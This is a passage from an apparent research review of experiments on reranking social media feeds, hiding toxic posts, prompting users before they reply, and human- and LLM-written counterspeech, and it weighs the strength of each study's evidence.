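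Pooling five different rankers is also open to criticism, since no platform would use the average of five algorithms. The researchers had committed to pooling in advance, so they did not decide to combine the groups after seeing the separate results. Stafford finds it striking that all five estimates point the same way, but goes too far in concluding that most alternatives would improve on what platforms use now. Stray and colleagues compared all five groups with the same control group, so if the control group became more polarized by chance, every ranker would look good.

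The team also tested ten main outcomes. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance would produce a fall in polarization this large about 2% of the time. With ten tests, the strictest common correction lowers the threshold to 0.5%. The fall in polarization doesn't meet that standard, but the decline in user experience does. However, four of the five rankers were built to reduce polarization, so this was the researchers' main prediction, which makes a chance finding less likely. Piccardi's experiment also makes the result more believable. Stray and colleagues point to a third study, in which the gap narrowed by about one point among people who subscribed on Facebook to news outlets from the other side.

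The results could also be biased because many people stopped answering. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week, 5,700 answered the survey before the election, and 3,739 answered the last one in January. Stray and colleagues found that people with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group, and that background characteristics predicted dropping out equally well in both. This makes serious bias unlikely, but a few people could still have left because they hated a ranker, while the same number left the control group for other reasons.

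The surveys also cover less than six months of treatment. Three of the rankers started only in October, so the last survey came three to four months after most participants' feeds changed. Stray and colleagues argue that users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, which would mean the novelty had worn off by the last survey.

It is harder to say where else the results would apply. Participants were all Americans, 62% of them leaned Democratic, and all did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. Most countries don't have two big parties, so even the thermometer gap would have to be redefined there. The effect may also differ between platforms. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before treatment, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer detectable. The remaining participants were only about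 half the sample, so the test was weak, but possibly much of the benefit came from X. Piccardi's experiment worked only on X, so it can't show whether the effect extends to other platforms.

### More news, the same opinions

If a feed's main problem is a shortage of good information, adding news should help more than reranking insults. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. Their browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab every ten minutes so that YouTube's algorithm would treat the person as a news viewer. It didn't directly change what people saw.

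The videos came from 39 outlets that experts had rated as reliable and reasonably balanced. A quarter of the videos were from left-leaning channels, a quarter from right-leaning channels and half from centrist ones. The researchers recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users in late 2022, ran the nudge for two weeks, and analysed data from the 1,188 who used YouTube enough to be included.

In the nudged group, news rose from 4.5% of the videos watched to almost 19%, and from about 8% of recommendations to 16%. In the week after the nudge stopped, news still made up almost 9% of what these people watched. Their recommendations also became more politically mixed, particularly for conservatives, and they didn't use YouTube any less. A banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section, had no detectable effect on another group.

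But Yu and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization, people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, political participation or support for democratic norms. This may still be consistent with the result for *Add News*, which came from some of the same researchers. Only 430 people received the nudge, and 336 were in the control group, far too few to detect an effect of 0.044 SD. The surveys also came after two weeks instead of several months.

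Both experiments cast doubt on the popular theory that news in a feed makes people better informed. Neither group learned more about current events or got better at judging claims, so if *Add News* did reduce hostility, it probably didn't do so by informing people. The stories may instead have taken up space that angrier posts would have filled. Analysing the text of the 196 million items that participants saw could show whether this happened, but Stray and colleagues have not yet done so.

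### What if everyone's feed changed?

Supporters of reranking argue that these experiments understate its potential, because only the participants' feeds changed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of its algorithms. The change would reach phones. People who became less polarized would share less polarizing material, improving other people's feeds. And journalists, politicians and influencers would adapt to an algorithm that rewarded constructive posts.

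The first reason is sound, because more exposure should produce a larger effect. The other two describe second-order effects, which work through changes in what people post, and neither experiment could measure them. The post also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but no one has shown either. Although a platform can leave an algorithm on permanently, it is unknown whether the algorithm's influence on users grows, holds steady or fades after the fourth month.

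For the network effect to work, people who see less hostility must write less of it. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, which made them more inclined to write similar ones. A bridging algorithm reduced this content, but people then underestimated how common some of it was.

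Intentions on a simulated site are weak evidence of behaviour on a real one. In the eight-week Bluesky experiment, engagement ranking did not detectably change what people posted. William Brady, who led the experiment, told Northwestern University that engagement ranking shapes the information around people "more reliably than it shapes individual actions". This is the best field evidence so far on the first link in the chain, and it is discouraging. But two months may be too short for habits to change, and Bluesky's users, who lean left, may have had fewer opponents to argue with.

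A rough calculation shows how much the network effect would have to do. Suppose that reranking cuts the number of hostile posts people see by 10%, and that people who see 10% fewer also write 2% fewer. (Both numbers are invented.) The posts they don't write reduce everyone's exposure by another 2%, which reduces writing by a further 0.4%, and so on:

10% + 2% + 0.4% + … = 10% ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%

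The network adds a quarter to the original effect. It would double that effect if people wrote 5% fewer hostile posts for every 10% fewer they saw. If they don't change what they write, as on Bluesky, the network adds nothing.

Creators' incentives could matter more, because people who post for a living watch their reach closely. A campaign manager who finds that insults no longer spread has a reason to stop writing them, regardless of how they feel about the other party. Stray and colleagues cite theory and observed cases of creators changing what they produce to suit an algorithm.

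Creators may not change their posts in the way the designers hoped. The Challenge's rankers were also going to reward nuance, until the team discovered that the nuance classifier was mostly measuring the length of a comment. The mistake would have done little harm in a six-month trial that nobody outside knew how to exploit, but on a platform with millions of ambitious writers it would have led to longer posts. Creators could just as easily learn to open an attack with a touching personal story, since both Perspective rankers give points for personal stories.

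The Challenge's extension collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, and Stray and colleagues plan to report whether those with altered feeds wrote less toxic ones. This may soon settle part of the question, because it would test the first link in the network effect on three large platforms. Testing how creators respond is harder, because a politician won't adjust to a feed that only a few thousand followers see. A platform would have to change the ranking for most of a creator's audience at once, for example by introducing the new ranking in some countries or regions before others.

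Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that would let users of Bluesky and related apps choose prosocial feeds. The project will show whether people want such feeds. But writers will have little reason to care how these feeds rank their posts unless a large share of readers switch to them.

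## Does hiding abusive posts help the people who would have seen them?

Reranking leaves a hostile post somewhere in the feed, while a stricter filter removes it. Removal may not help every would-be reader equally, because an abusive post affects people in different ways. It may frighten its target, merely annoy a bystander who scrolls past, and endanger people who never open the app if it helps someone organise violence.

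The best experiments have tested bystanders, and the results are mixed at best. In one, hiding toxic posts made people's own posts less toxic, but in another it worsened their anxiety and depression. A German law that forced platforms to remove hate speech seems to have helped the wider public by reducing hate crime. There is hardly any evidence on whether hiding abuse helps its targets.

### What readers do when toxic posts disappear

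The first test of this in people's real feeds used the browser extension that ProMarket described. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in 2022, mostly through ads on Twitter, and published the results in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). For two weeks the extension only recorded what participants saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid any text that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, the open classifier. This removed about 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the group would have seen, and cut the average toxicity of the text they saw by 73%.

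People in this group used the platforms less. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook (9% less) and saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. But they also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. A platform that hides abusive posts when its rivals don't may therefore lose business to them, and its users may still read abuse there.

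People spend more time with posts that many of them would call unpleasant. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts, the answers suggested that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. They did not want more for a post that merely contained swearing, which they found more entertaining than a clean version. We therefore can't tell from a fall in engagement whether a filter has made readers better or worse off, and a filter based on toxicity removes some posts that readers enjoy.

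### Is toxicity contagious?

The extension did not alter participants' own posts and comments, but these became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This is the best evidence so far for the network effect that supporters of reranking hope for. If the effect is proportional, seeing 10% less toxicity would make people's own posts about 3% to 4% less toxic. In the earlier calculation of the network effect, that would increase the original reduction by roughly half to two thirds.

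A much larger study found no such effect. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials, each with 100,000 members, on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join with their real names and addresses. In the first, Nextdoor hid comments only after someone had reported them. Most people had already read them by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Perspective to score posts and comments as soon as they appeared, and hid those that scored 0.70 or more. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Members didn't visit more or less often, and they didn't write fewer offensive posts or comments.

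Despite the 95% figure, the second trial was a much weaker test than the extension, because Nextdoor had very little offensive material to begin with. Going by the published averages, about one in 1,700 posts that members viewed was offensive enough for the filter to hide, while the extension hid about one item in 14. Removing one post in 1,700 would be unlikely to change anyone's habits or reduce visits to the platform.

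The trial could also have missed a fairly large effect on what people wrote. Members wrote so few offensive comments that, by a rough calculation, the trial could reliably detect only a fall of about half or more. It would probably have missed a fall of 25% or 30%.

The two studies are therefore compatible, since a strict filter on a hostile platform may make people's own posts milder even if a lenient filter on a polite one makes no visible difference. People often write angry posts in reply to other angry posts, so hiding those posts on Facebook and Twitter may simply have left participants with less to argue about. If so, "contagion" may be the wrong word for what happened.

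Hiding a post also doesn't teach its author to follow the rules. Grüning and Katsaros cite an earlier study of Facebook in which people became less likely to break the rules again after the platform removed their comments, but not after it hid them. They point out that only the people whose comments were removed received a notice.

### The effect on readers' mental health

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that making people's feeds less toxic worsened their mental health.

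They recruited Americans who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a desktop computer, in one wave during the 2024 election campaign and another in the summer of 2025. They told participants only that the study was about improving their experience of social media. The extension then put each person in one of four groups:

- Two groups stopped seeing posts and comments with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.33. For one of them, the extension also hid text that scored above 0.7 for alienation.
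- A third group lost about the same amount of content, chosen at random.
- The fourth group lost nothing.

The filter hid nearly all toxic content, which made up 7.75% of what the control groups saw and 0.05% of what the filtered groups saw. Participants answered two questionnaires that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression, once before the study and again after six weeks. They reported how often in the past two weeks they had had symptoms such as trouble sleeping, feeling nervous or feeling like a failure. The main analysis covers 664 people and combines the answers into one index, on which a higher score means worse symptoms.

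| Comparison | Difference in symptoms (SD) |
|---|---|
| Toxic posts hidden, against both control groups | +0.15 |
| Toxic posts hidden, against random posts hidden | +0.20 |
| Random posts hidden, against nothing hidden | −0.08, not distinguishable from zero |

On the questionnaires, anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and depression scores by 1 point on a scale from 0 to 27. The share of people above the cutoff for moderate symptoms on at least one scale rose by 12.1 percentage points. It had been about 31% before the study began. Passing a cutoff isn't a diagnosis, and someone just below it could pass it with a single extra point.

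The random-hiding group matters because any change to a feed might unsettle people. On Facebook, for example, the extension replaced each hidden comment with "Deleted comment", which could have made anyone feel left out. But people who had random posts hidden did not get worse, so the harm seems to have come from losing toxic posts. Participants in the filtered groups were also no more likely than others to say that their experience of social media had changed, so they probably had not guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly. The two waves gave similar results, and symptoms were still higher after twelve weeks.

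There are still good reasons for caution. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. Fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled were in the main analysis, although the filter did not make people more likely to drop out. The effect is also suspiciously large. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two experiments in which giving up Facebook completely before an election improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 to 0.09 SD. It would be strange if hiding one post in 13 harmed people more than leaving Facebook helped them. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, with far more participants, detected no change in well-being, though it moved toxic posts instead of hiding them and did not use these clinical scales. Until someone repeats the study, it is safest not to promise readers that a toxicity filter will improve their mental health.

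The threshold of 0.33 also matters, because the filter could hide a post that two thirds of readers would not object to. Many of the hidden posts probably came from friends swearing about their day or ranting about the news. The study tested hiding rude posts in general, and a filter that hid only threats and slurs might have a different effect.

### Why might readers feel worse?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter made people lonelier. Even a rude post from a friend shows that the friend is around, what they care about and whom they are arguing with, so people who stop seeing such posts lose some company as well as the hostility.

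Several results fit this explanation. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, more than anything else the team measured. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from friends and other ordinary accounts rather than from public figures and organisations. It was also greater for people who mainly used Facebook (0.17 SD) or X (0.21 SD) than for those who mainly used Reddit (0.01 SD), where people follow topics more than they follow each other.

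The effect also seems to depend on people's politics. Symptoms rose by 0.19 SD among Democrats and 0.16 SD among Republicans, but by only 0.03 SD among independents. Most of the toxic political posts that clearly took a side took the reader's own. On Facebook, 48% favoured the reader's party, 11% favoured the other party, and the rest were ambiguous. The filter may therefore have made people feel that fewer others were fighting for their cause.

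When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts from people's own side to their feeds, those people felt colder towards the other party. But if such posts also comfort people, a platform that hid them to reduce hostility might take away that comfort.

The evidence for an effect on loneliness is weaker than the evidence for the rise in symptoms. The team added the loneliness questions partway through, so the 0.34 SD estimate rests on 342 survey responses from about 171 people who answered twice. Including later answers from the first wave reduces the estimate to 0.21 SD. The study didn't randomize how many friends people had in their feeds or whether they preferred Reddit, so those comparisons could reflect other differences between users. The team also tested whether people missed having badly behaved strangers to compare themselves with. Participants' opinions of themselves relative to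 others fell, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

The filter also did not make people less angry. Piccardi's participants did report less anger when they saw fewer hostile posts, but they answered while they were scrolling, so the relief may be real but last only minutes.

### Hate crime and the wider public

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues studied readers, and they say their results can't be weighed against moderation's benefits to people whom toxic posts attack or endanger. They do not conclude that platforms should stop moderating.

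Some of the best evidence on those benefits comes from Germany. From January 2018, large platforms there faced fines of up to €50 million under a law known as NetzDG if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) compared municipalities where the law should have mattered more with those where it should have mattered less. They used the share of residents who followed the far-right party AfD on Facebook as a measure of how much anti-refugee content people in each municipality had been seeing.

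After the law took effect, attacks and other incidents against refugees fell further in places with many AfD followers than in places with few. Each extra standard deviation of followers was associated with a 1% fall. Hate crime had followed similar trends in both groups before the law, which makes it more likely that the law caused the difference. The researchers also compared Germany as a whole with a combination of 21 other countries, and estimated that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. That estimate is less certain, because it relies on a single country and on how well the others approximate what would have happened there without the law.

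The law does not seem to have made social media users like refugees more, since surveys that followed the same people over time found no improvement in their attitudes. The law's effect on attacks was twice as large for those with several perpetrators as for those with only one, which suggests that it made attacks harder to organise.

The law made platforms delete posts, while an AI feed filter only hides them from people who weren't looking for them. Someone who wants to join an attack on a refugee shelter will look for the post or already follows its author. If online hate leads to violence mainly by helping attackers coordinate, hiding posts from ordinary readers may prevent very little of that violence.

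The law may also have made the platforms more attractive. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the number of people using them rose by 8.1%. This is compatible with the fall in time on Facebook in the extension experiment, because toxic posts could keep existing users scrolling but put other people off joining. If that is right, short experiments on existing users overestimate how much usage a platform loses by moderating.

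A drawback of deletion is that it can remove legal speech. In a study of deleted comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, described in Tech Policy Press, between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. Platforms may ban legal abuse, so not all of these deletions were mistakes. But a law against illegal hate speech probably leads nervous companies to delete much more than it requires.

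### What helps the people under attack?

Targets of abuse can be harmed by what they see themselves or by what other people see about them. A filter on replies and messages can spare someone hundreds of insults, but it doesn't help a woman whose former partner is sharing intimate photographs of her, because the harm lies in other people seeing them. A filter could also be dangerous if it hid a credible threat that the target needed to report to the police.

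People targeted by abuse tend to want more than to have the posts hidden. *Protecting People Online*, an article from MIDAS, a research institute at the University of Michigan, describes a survey of nearly 4,000 people in 14 regions. Women in the survey strongly favoured fast removal and permanent bans for repeat offenders, and thought temporary suspensions and financial compensation would be much less effective.

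*The Economics of Content Moderation* (Jiménez-Durán, 2021) describes a rare experiment that measured how moderation affects the targets of abuse. Jiménez-Durán collected 6,000 tweets that either denied the Holocaust or contained slurs, almost all about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Over the next three weeks, the people whom the reported tweets had replied to spent about 10% more time on Twitter, judging by their tweets and likes. The increase was 13.4% where human raters had labelled the tweet an attack. The people who posted the reported tweets behaved as before.

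This suggests that targets return to the conversation when a platform acts against their attackers, but the result is hard to explain. Reporting a tweet raised its chance of removal by only 1.4 percentage points. Twitter told Jiménez-Durán that it had found violations by another 6.6% of the accounts he reported, and it may have punished more without telling him. If there were no other sanctions, the targets whose attackers were sanctioned would have had to more than double their time on Twitter to produce an average rise of 10%.

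People who post more don't always feel safer, since they may be defending themselves. But a drop in activity can be a warning sign. Ferrali and Larreguy (2024), in *Combating the Harassment of Online Activists in Authoritarian Settings*, studied a campaign in which an organisation reported abuse of opposition activists and sent the activists messages of support. Those who received the message privately seemed to post slightly more, and those who received it publicly seemed to post slightly less, perhaps because they feared retaliation. Neither change was clear on its own, but the difference between the two groups was, so help that draws attention to a target may backfire.

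Platforms and other organisations already run many tools for targets, but what they publish is mostly counts:

- **Filters on replies.** In October 2025 Bluesky began putting toxic replies behind an extra click, unless the reader follows the person who wrote them. Bluesky (2026) reports that daily complaints about antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%. There was no control group, and complaints of all kinds had been falling through the year. Fewer complaints could also mean that fewer bystanders saw the abuse, while its targets still opened it.
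- **Filters for public figures.** During the group stage of the 2026 World Cup, football's governing body scanned over 6 million posts and comments for abuse of players and others. According to FIFA (2026), software passed 225,000 of them to human reviewers, who judged 89,000 abusive, and the service hid 181,000 comments. A separate announcement by FIFA gives a figure of more than 7 million "potentially harmful" posts and comments for the tournament, so the two probably count different things. Neither figure shows whether players felt or slept any better.
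- **Limits on pile-ons.** Bluesky lets people detach their post from someone else's quotation of it, which makes it harder for a hostile account to send its followers after them. It also hides user-made lists with abusive names from everyone but their creator, who can get the list back by renaming it.
- **Voice moderation.** *Call of Duty*, a shooting game, has used software called ToxMod since August 2023 to listen to players' voice chat. It analyses the words, the volume and the emotion in a voice to detect abuse. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025) draws on data from 15.6 million matches, but the data record which players the software flagged, not how their targets fared. Because voice chat is live, a flag usually comes too late to spare anyone the insult. It can only help to punish or deter the speaker.

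Researchers still lack a trial that randomly gives some targets of abuse a filter and measures their fear, their sleep, whether they keep posting, and how many real threats they miss. Because refusing protection to half of a group of people under attack would be hard to defend, a platform could instead compare a strict filter with a lenient one, or introduce a new tool for some people a few weeks before others. FIFA could run such a trial at its next tournament with software it already has.

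### Gentler ways to hide a post

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest covering toxic posts with a warning that readers can tap through. People who value a friend's rants could still read them, and others could scroll past. Users could also set their own threshold, which would suit someone who minds slurs but not swearing. Neither idea has been tested in a trial like the one that prompted it, so we can only guess that a warning would avoid the harm to mental health.

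Telling people what has happened to their posts might do more to change their behaviour. Grüning and Katsaros recommend combining filters with notices, and the EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to notify people when their posts are removed or demoted. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) propose using language models to soften hateful wording instead of removing the post. This would preserve more of what the person meant, but many people would rather have a post hidden than have it reworded under their name.

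Another suggestion is to filter friends' posts less strictly than posts by public figures and institutions, because the filter seemed to harm readers most when it removed friends' posts. Bluesky's reply filter already does something similar by exempting accounts the reader follows. This is a sensible default for bystanders, but it could be the wrong one for targets of abuse. Bullies are often classmates, colleagues or former partners, so targets need to be able to switch the exemption off.

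## Can AI head off or answer abuse without hiding it?

A filter acts on a post that someone has already written, and in the Nextdoor trials filtering had no detectable effect on what members wrote afterwards. AI can also prompt people to reconsider a hostile message before they send it, reply to abuse that is already public, or help people who are arguing to express themselves better.

Prompting users before they post has the best evidence, from a very large trial, but the effect was small. Replies written by people have persuaded a few users to delete their hateful posts, while replies written by LLMs have mostly failed to change users' behavior. AI that rewords messages or mediates has improved conversations set up by researchers, but in the one experiment with a long follow-up, the benefit had disappeared within three months.

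### Asking people to think again

In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) describe a test that Twitter ran in early 2021, when all three worked there. When someone wrote a reply in English to another user and pressed "Reply", a classifier estimated how likely the text was to contain threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. If the score passed a threshold, the app held the reply back and showed it to the writer again, with a prompt to edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. Nobody saw the prompt more than twice a day.

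Most of the prompts were justified. Before the test, human raters judged 1,929 replies that would have triggered a prompt, and in 95% of cases a majority of raters called the reply toxic. That precision is far higher than hate speech classifiers achieve on ordinary tweets, probably because Twitter could set a high threshold and let milder abuse through.

The test covered 219,052 people over six weeks, and a randomly chosen half could see the prompt. They sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were less offensive than the original, 3 were more offensive, and 60 were about the same, including 18 in which the author had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.

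Overall, people who could see the prompt sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, or about 5.8 each instead of 6.2. They did not send fewer replies in total, so the prompt doesn't seem to have discouraged them from replying. The effect was small partly because only about a third of offensive replies qualified for a prompt, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Twitter used the same classifier to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies, so some replies with disguised swear words may have counted as improvements.

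The prompt had some effect on later behaviour. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Of the answers that prompted users received, 2.9% were offensive, against 3.1% for the control group. That difference is tiny, but it is evidence from a real platform that when one person is less hostile, others are too.

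People got used to the prompt. They cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and fewer each time after that, so Katsaros and colleagues recommend varying the wording and design. The six-week study was too short to show how much of the effect would last a year. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok had already introduced similar prompts by then, but had not published detailed results.

### Answering hate with a reply

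Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hateful speech and leaves the original post in place. Campaigners used it long before LLMs could write it, and early experiments tested messages written by people.

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets in the winter of 2020–21. The researchers publicly replied to some of them within a day, using accounts created for the experiment. Some replies appealed to empathy, for example by saying that such language hurts African Americans. Others warned that friends and family could see the tweet, and others used a funny picture of an animal.

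Only the appeals to empathy had consistent effects. They made people 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet, and over the next four weeks these people sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average. But they also sent about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, and the share that were xenophobic did not detectably change, so the replies may have just made people tweet less overall. After correction for the number of outcomes, none of these results quite met the usual standard for statistical significance.

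*Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested replies to 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Some replies asked users to compare their target's experience with a time they had been attacked online themselves. Replies that encouraged users to see a minority's point of view raised the share who deleted their tweet from 5.1% to 8.7%, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. Simple disapproval had no clear effect on deletions, and neither approach detectably changed the share of xenophobic posts over the next four weeks.

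The tweets that received these replies also got fewer likes, about 0.9 on average instead of 2.0. That result is less certain than the one for deletions, but it suggests that counterspeech may influence onlookers as well as authors. Authors sent 418 answers to the researchers' accounts, of which 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the attack or turned on the account that had challenged them. Replying to abuse every day takes a lot of patience, which is one of the main arguments for having software do it.

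### Replies written by an LLM

An LLM can also tailor each reply to the post, which should make it more persuasive than a stock message. *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested this on 2,664 people who posted hateful content on X in the summer of 2024. It compared stock messages with ones that Meta's Llama 3 wrote for the particular post. Messages of both kinds either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, such as damage to the poster's reputation.

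| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Standard appeal to empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| LLM appeal to empathy | 3.7%* | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Standard warning | 7.7% | 8.04* | +1.9% |
| LLM warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

An asterisk marks a difference from sending no reply that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Only the standard warning clearly helped, and people who received it wrote about one fewer hateful post in two weeks. The LLM's warning did worse than the standard one by 0.84 posts, and toxicity rose more after the LLM's appeals to empathy than after the standard appeals.

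Bär and colleagues suggest that people may have recognised the tailored messages as machine-written and felt deceived. This can't be the whole explanation, because the standard, human-written appeals to empathy seemed to reduce deletions by almost as much as the LLM's. X may also have changed since the earlier experiments, so that people had less to fear from posting hate. The researchers made 18 main comparisons, of which about one would look significant by chance. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that tailoring helps, but only moderate evidence that it does harm. Llama 3 was also much weaker than the models of late 2026.

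LLM replies may still influence onlookers. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 automatic replies to tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement fell by over 20% for tweets with at least ten views. This fits the fall in likes that Gennaro and colleagues found, and it doesn't contradict the results from X, which concern the people who wrote the posts.

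*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes a method that tailors replies further by also using the poster's profile, the conversation and the community's norms. These replies can get higher quality ratings than generic ones. But a reply that raters like may still irritate the person it is aimed at, so the method needs to be tested on people who post hate.

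Improving the writing may not be the best way to improve counterspeech. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years from 2015. Simple opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they contained no facts. Almost anyone can write such a reply without an LLM. However, the study did not randomly assign replies, so calmer discussions may have attracted calmer replies.

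### A private talk with a chatbot

A public reply embarrasses its target and gives them an audience to perform for, so a private conversation might work better. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Taming toxic talk* with the help of moderators from seven large Reddit communities. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited 7,393 people whose comments moderators had removed and Perspective had scored as toxic. About 12% (893 people) agreed to take part without payment. Some formed a control group, and the rest received a message from what they knew was a chatbot.

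The early versions of the chatbot asked people why they had written the comment, and some of these versions told stories or cited the community's rules. Many people found the chatbot condescending. "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" one participant asked. Later versions were more casual and asked about online conversation in general, or about something the person was not proud of. Hostility appeared in 29% of the early conversations and 11% of the later ones, while signs of self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%. The later participants had also received a different invitation, which fewer people accepted, so the new approach may not explain all of the change.

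Some participants promised to do better, but none of the five versions detectably reduced toxic behaviour over the following month. People with a more hostile record were also less likely to have a good conversation, so the chatbot's best conversations may have been with those who least needed them. Each side typically sent only three messages, and the groups were small enough that the trial could have missed a modest improvement. Still, it shows that remorse in a chat does not reliably predict how someone will post later.

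### Rewording and mediation

AI can also help people who want to keep arguing. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, had 1,574 Americans chat online with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person got help from GPT-3, an early LLM. Every other turn, the model offered three rewrites of the message that person was about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of them, or keep the original.

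Writers accepted two thirds of the suggestions. Most of the benefit went to their partners, who rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than the control group did. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on respect for political opponents and their right to argue their views. In chats long enough for all four suggestions, that increase was about 6 points. The AI did not change anyone's position on guns, which Argyle and colleagues consider a strength because the tool was not meant to persuade. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect.

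LLMs can also mediate between people who disagree. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), participants in a dispute had an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the humans did and suggested more trade-offs, although the evidence that this led to better deals was weak. The human mediators were novices, so the result doesn't show that AI could replace a professional. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which an AI combined the views of small groups into shared statements. The statements increased agreement, but showing people each other's opinions did not.

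People in these experiments had agreed to talk to each other, unlike strangers insulting each other on Reddit. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tests LLMs on recorded Reddit quarrels, using simulated users to predict what would happen after the AI stepped in. Simulation is an inexpensive way to compare designs, but it can't show whether a furious real user would calm down.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examines political replies that people wrote using LLMs without a researcher's careful instructions. It reports that these replies were less hostile and toxic, whether people were answering allies or opponents. But the replies also tended to take on the political slant of the post they answered, which made the content of discussion more polarized. Average hostility could also fall because AI helps write more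 of the comments, even if people are no kinder in the ones they write alone. A platform that measured only toxicity would count the change as a success, because it would miss both the polarization and any lack of improvement in what people write alone.

### Should people know that a machine is replying?

Bär's team did not disclose that an LLM had written some of the replies. The researchers ran accounts with unisex English names and posted about things like a breathtaking sunset to make them look natural. They argue that X's users consent to public replies when they accept the terms of service. This argument is weak because agreeing to hear from other users is different from agreeing to take part in an experiment or to receive messages from software posing as a person. The team checked every reply for tone and bias and told people about the study afterwards, and fifteen opted out.

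Foote's team asked for consent first, so its results cover only the 12% who said yes. A platform that sent its chatbot to everyone would also reach the other 88%, who would probably be less receptive.

Disclosing that a bot is an AI may reduce its effect less than one might expect. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) ran two chatroom experiments with a bot that looked for missing arguments and introduced them. The bot widened the range of arguments people made, and telling them it was an AI did not significantly change this. Disclosure seems to matter more for empathy. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of research methods, cites a study in which AI-written empathy made people feel better understood, but less so once they knew a machine had produced it.

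If this pattern holds, a labelled bot should offer information and arguments, and leave sympathy to people. Hiding that it is a bot so that its sympathy still works would be risky for a platform, because users would eventually find out and might then doubt the human replies too. Rewording tools raise a subtler problem, because the writer knows that an AI helped but the reader may not. A reader who feels understood may be responding to a sentence that the writer chose from a list of AI suggestions.

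### Referees or assistants?

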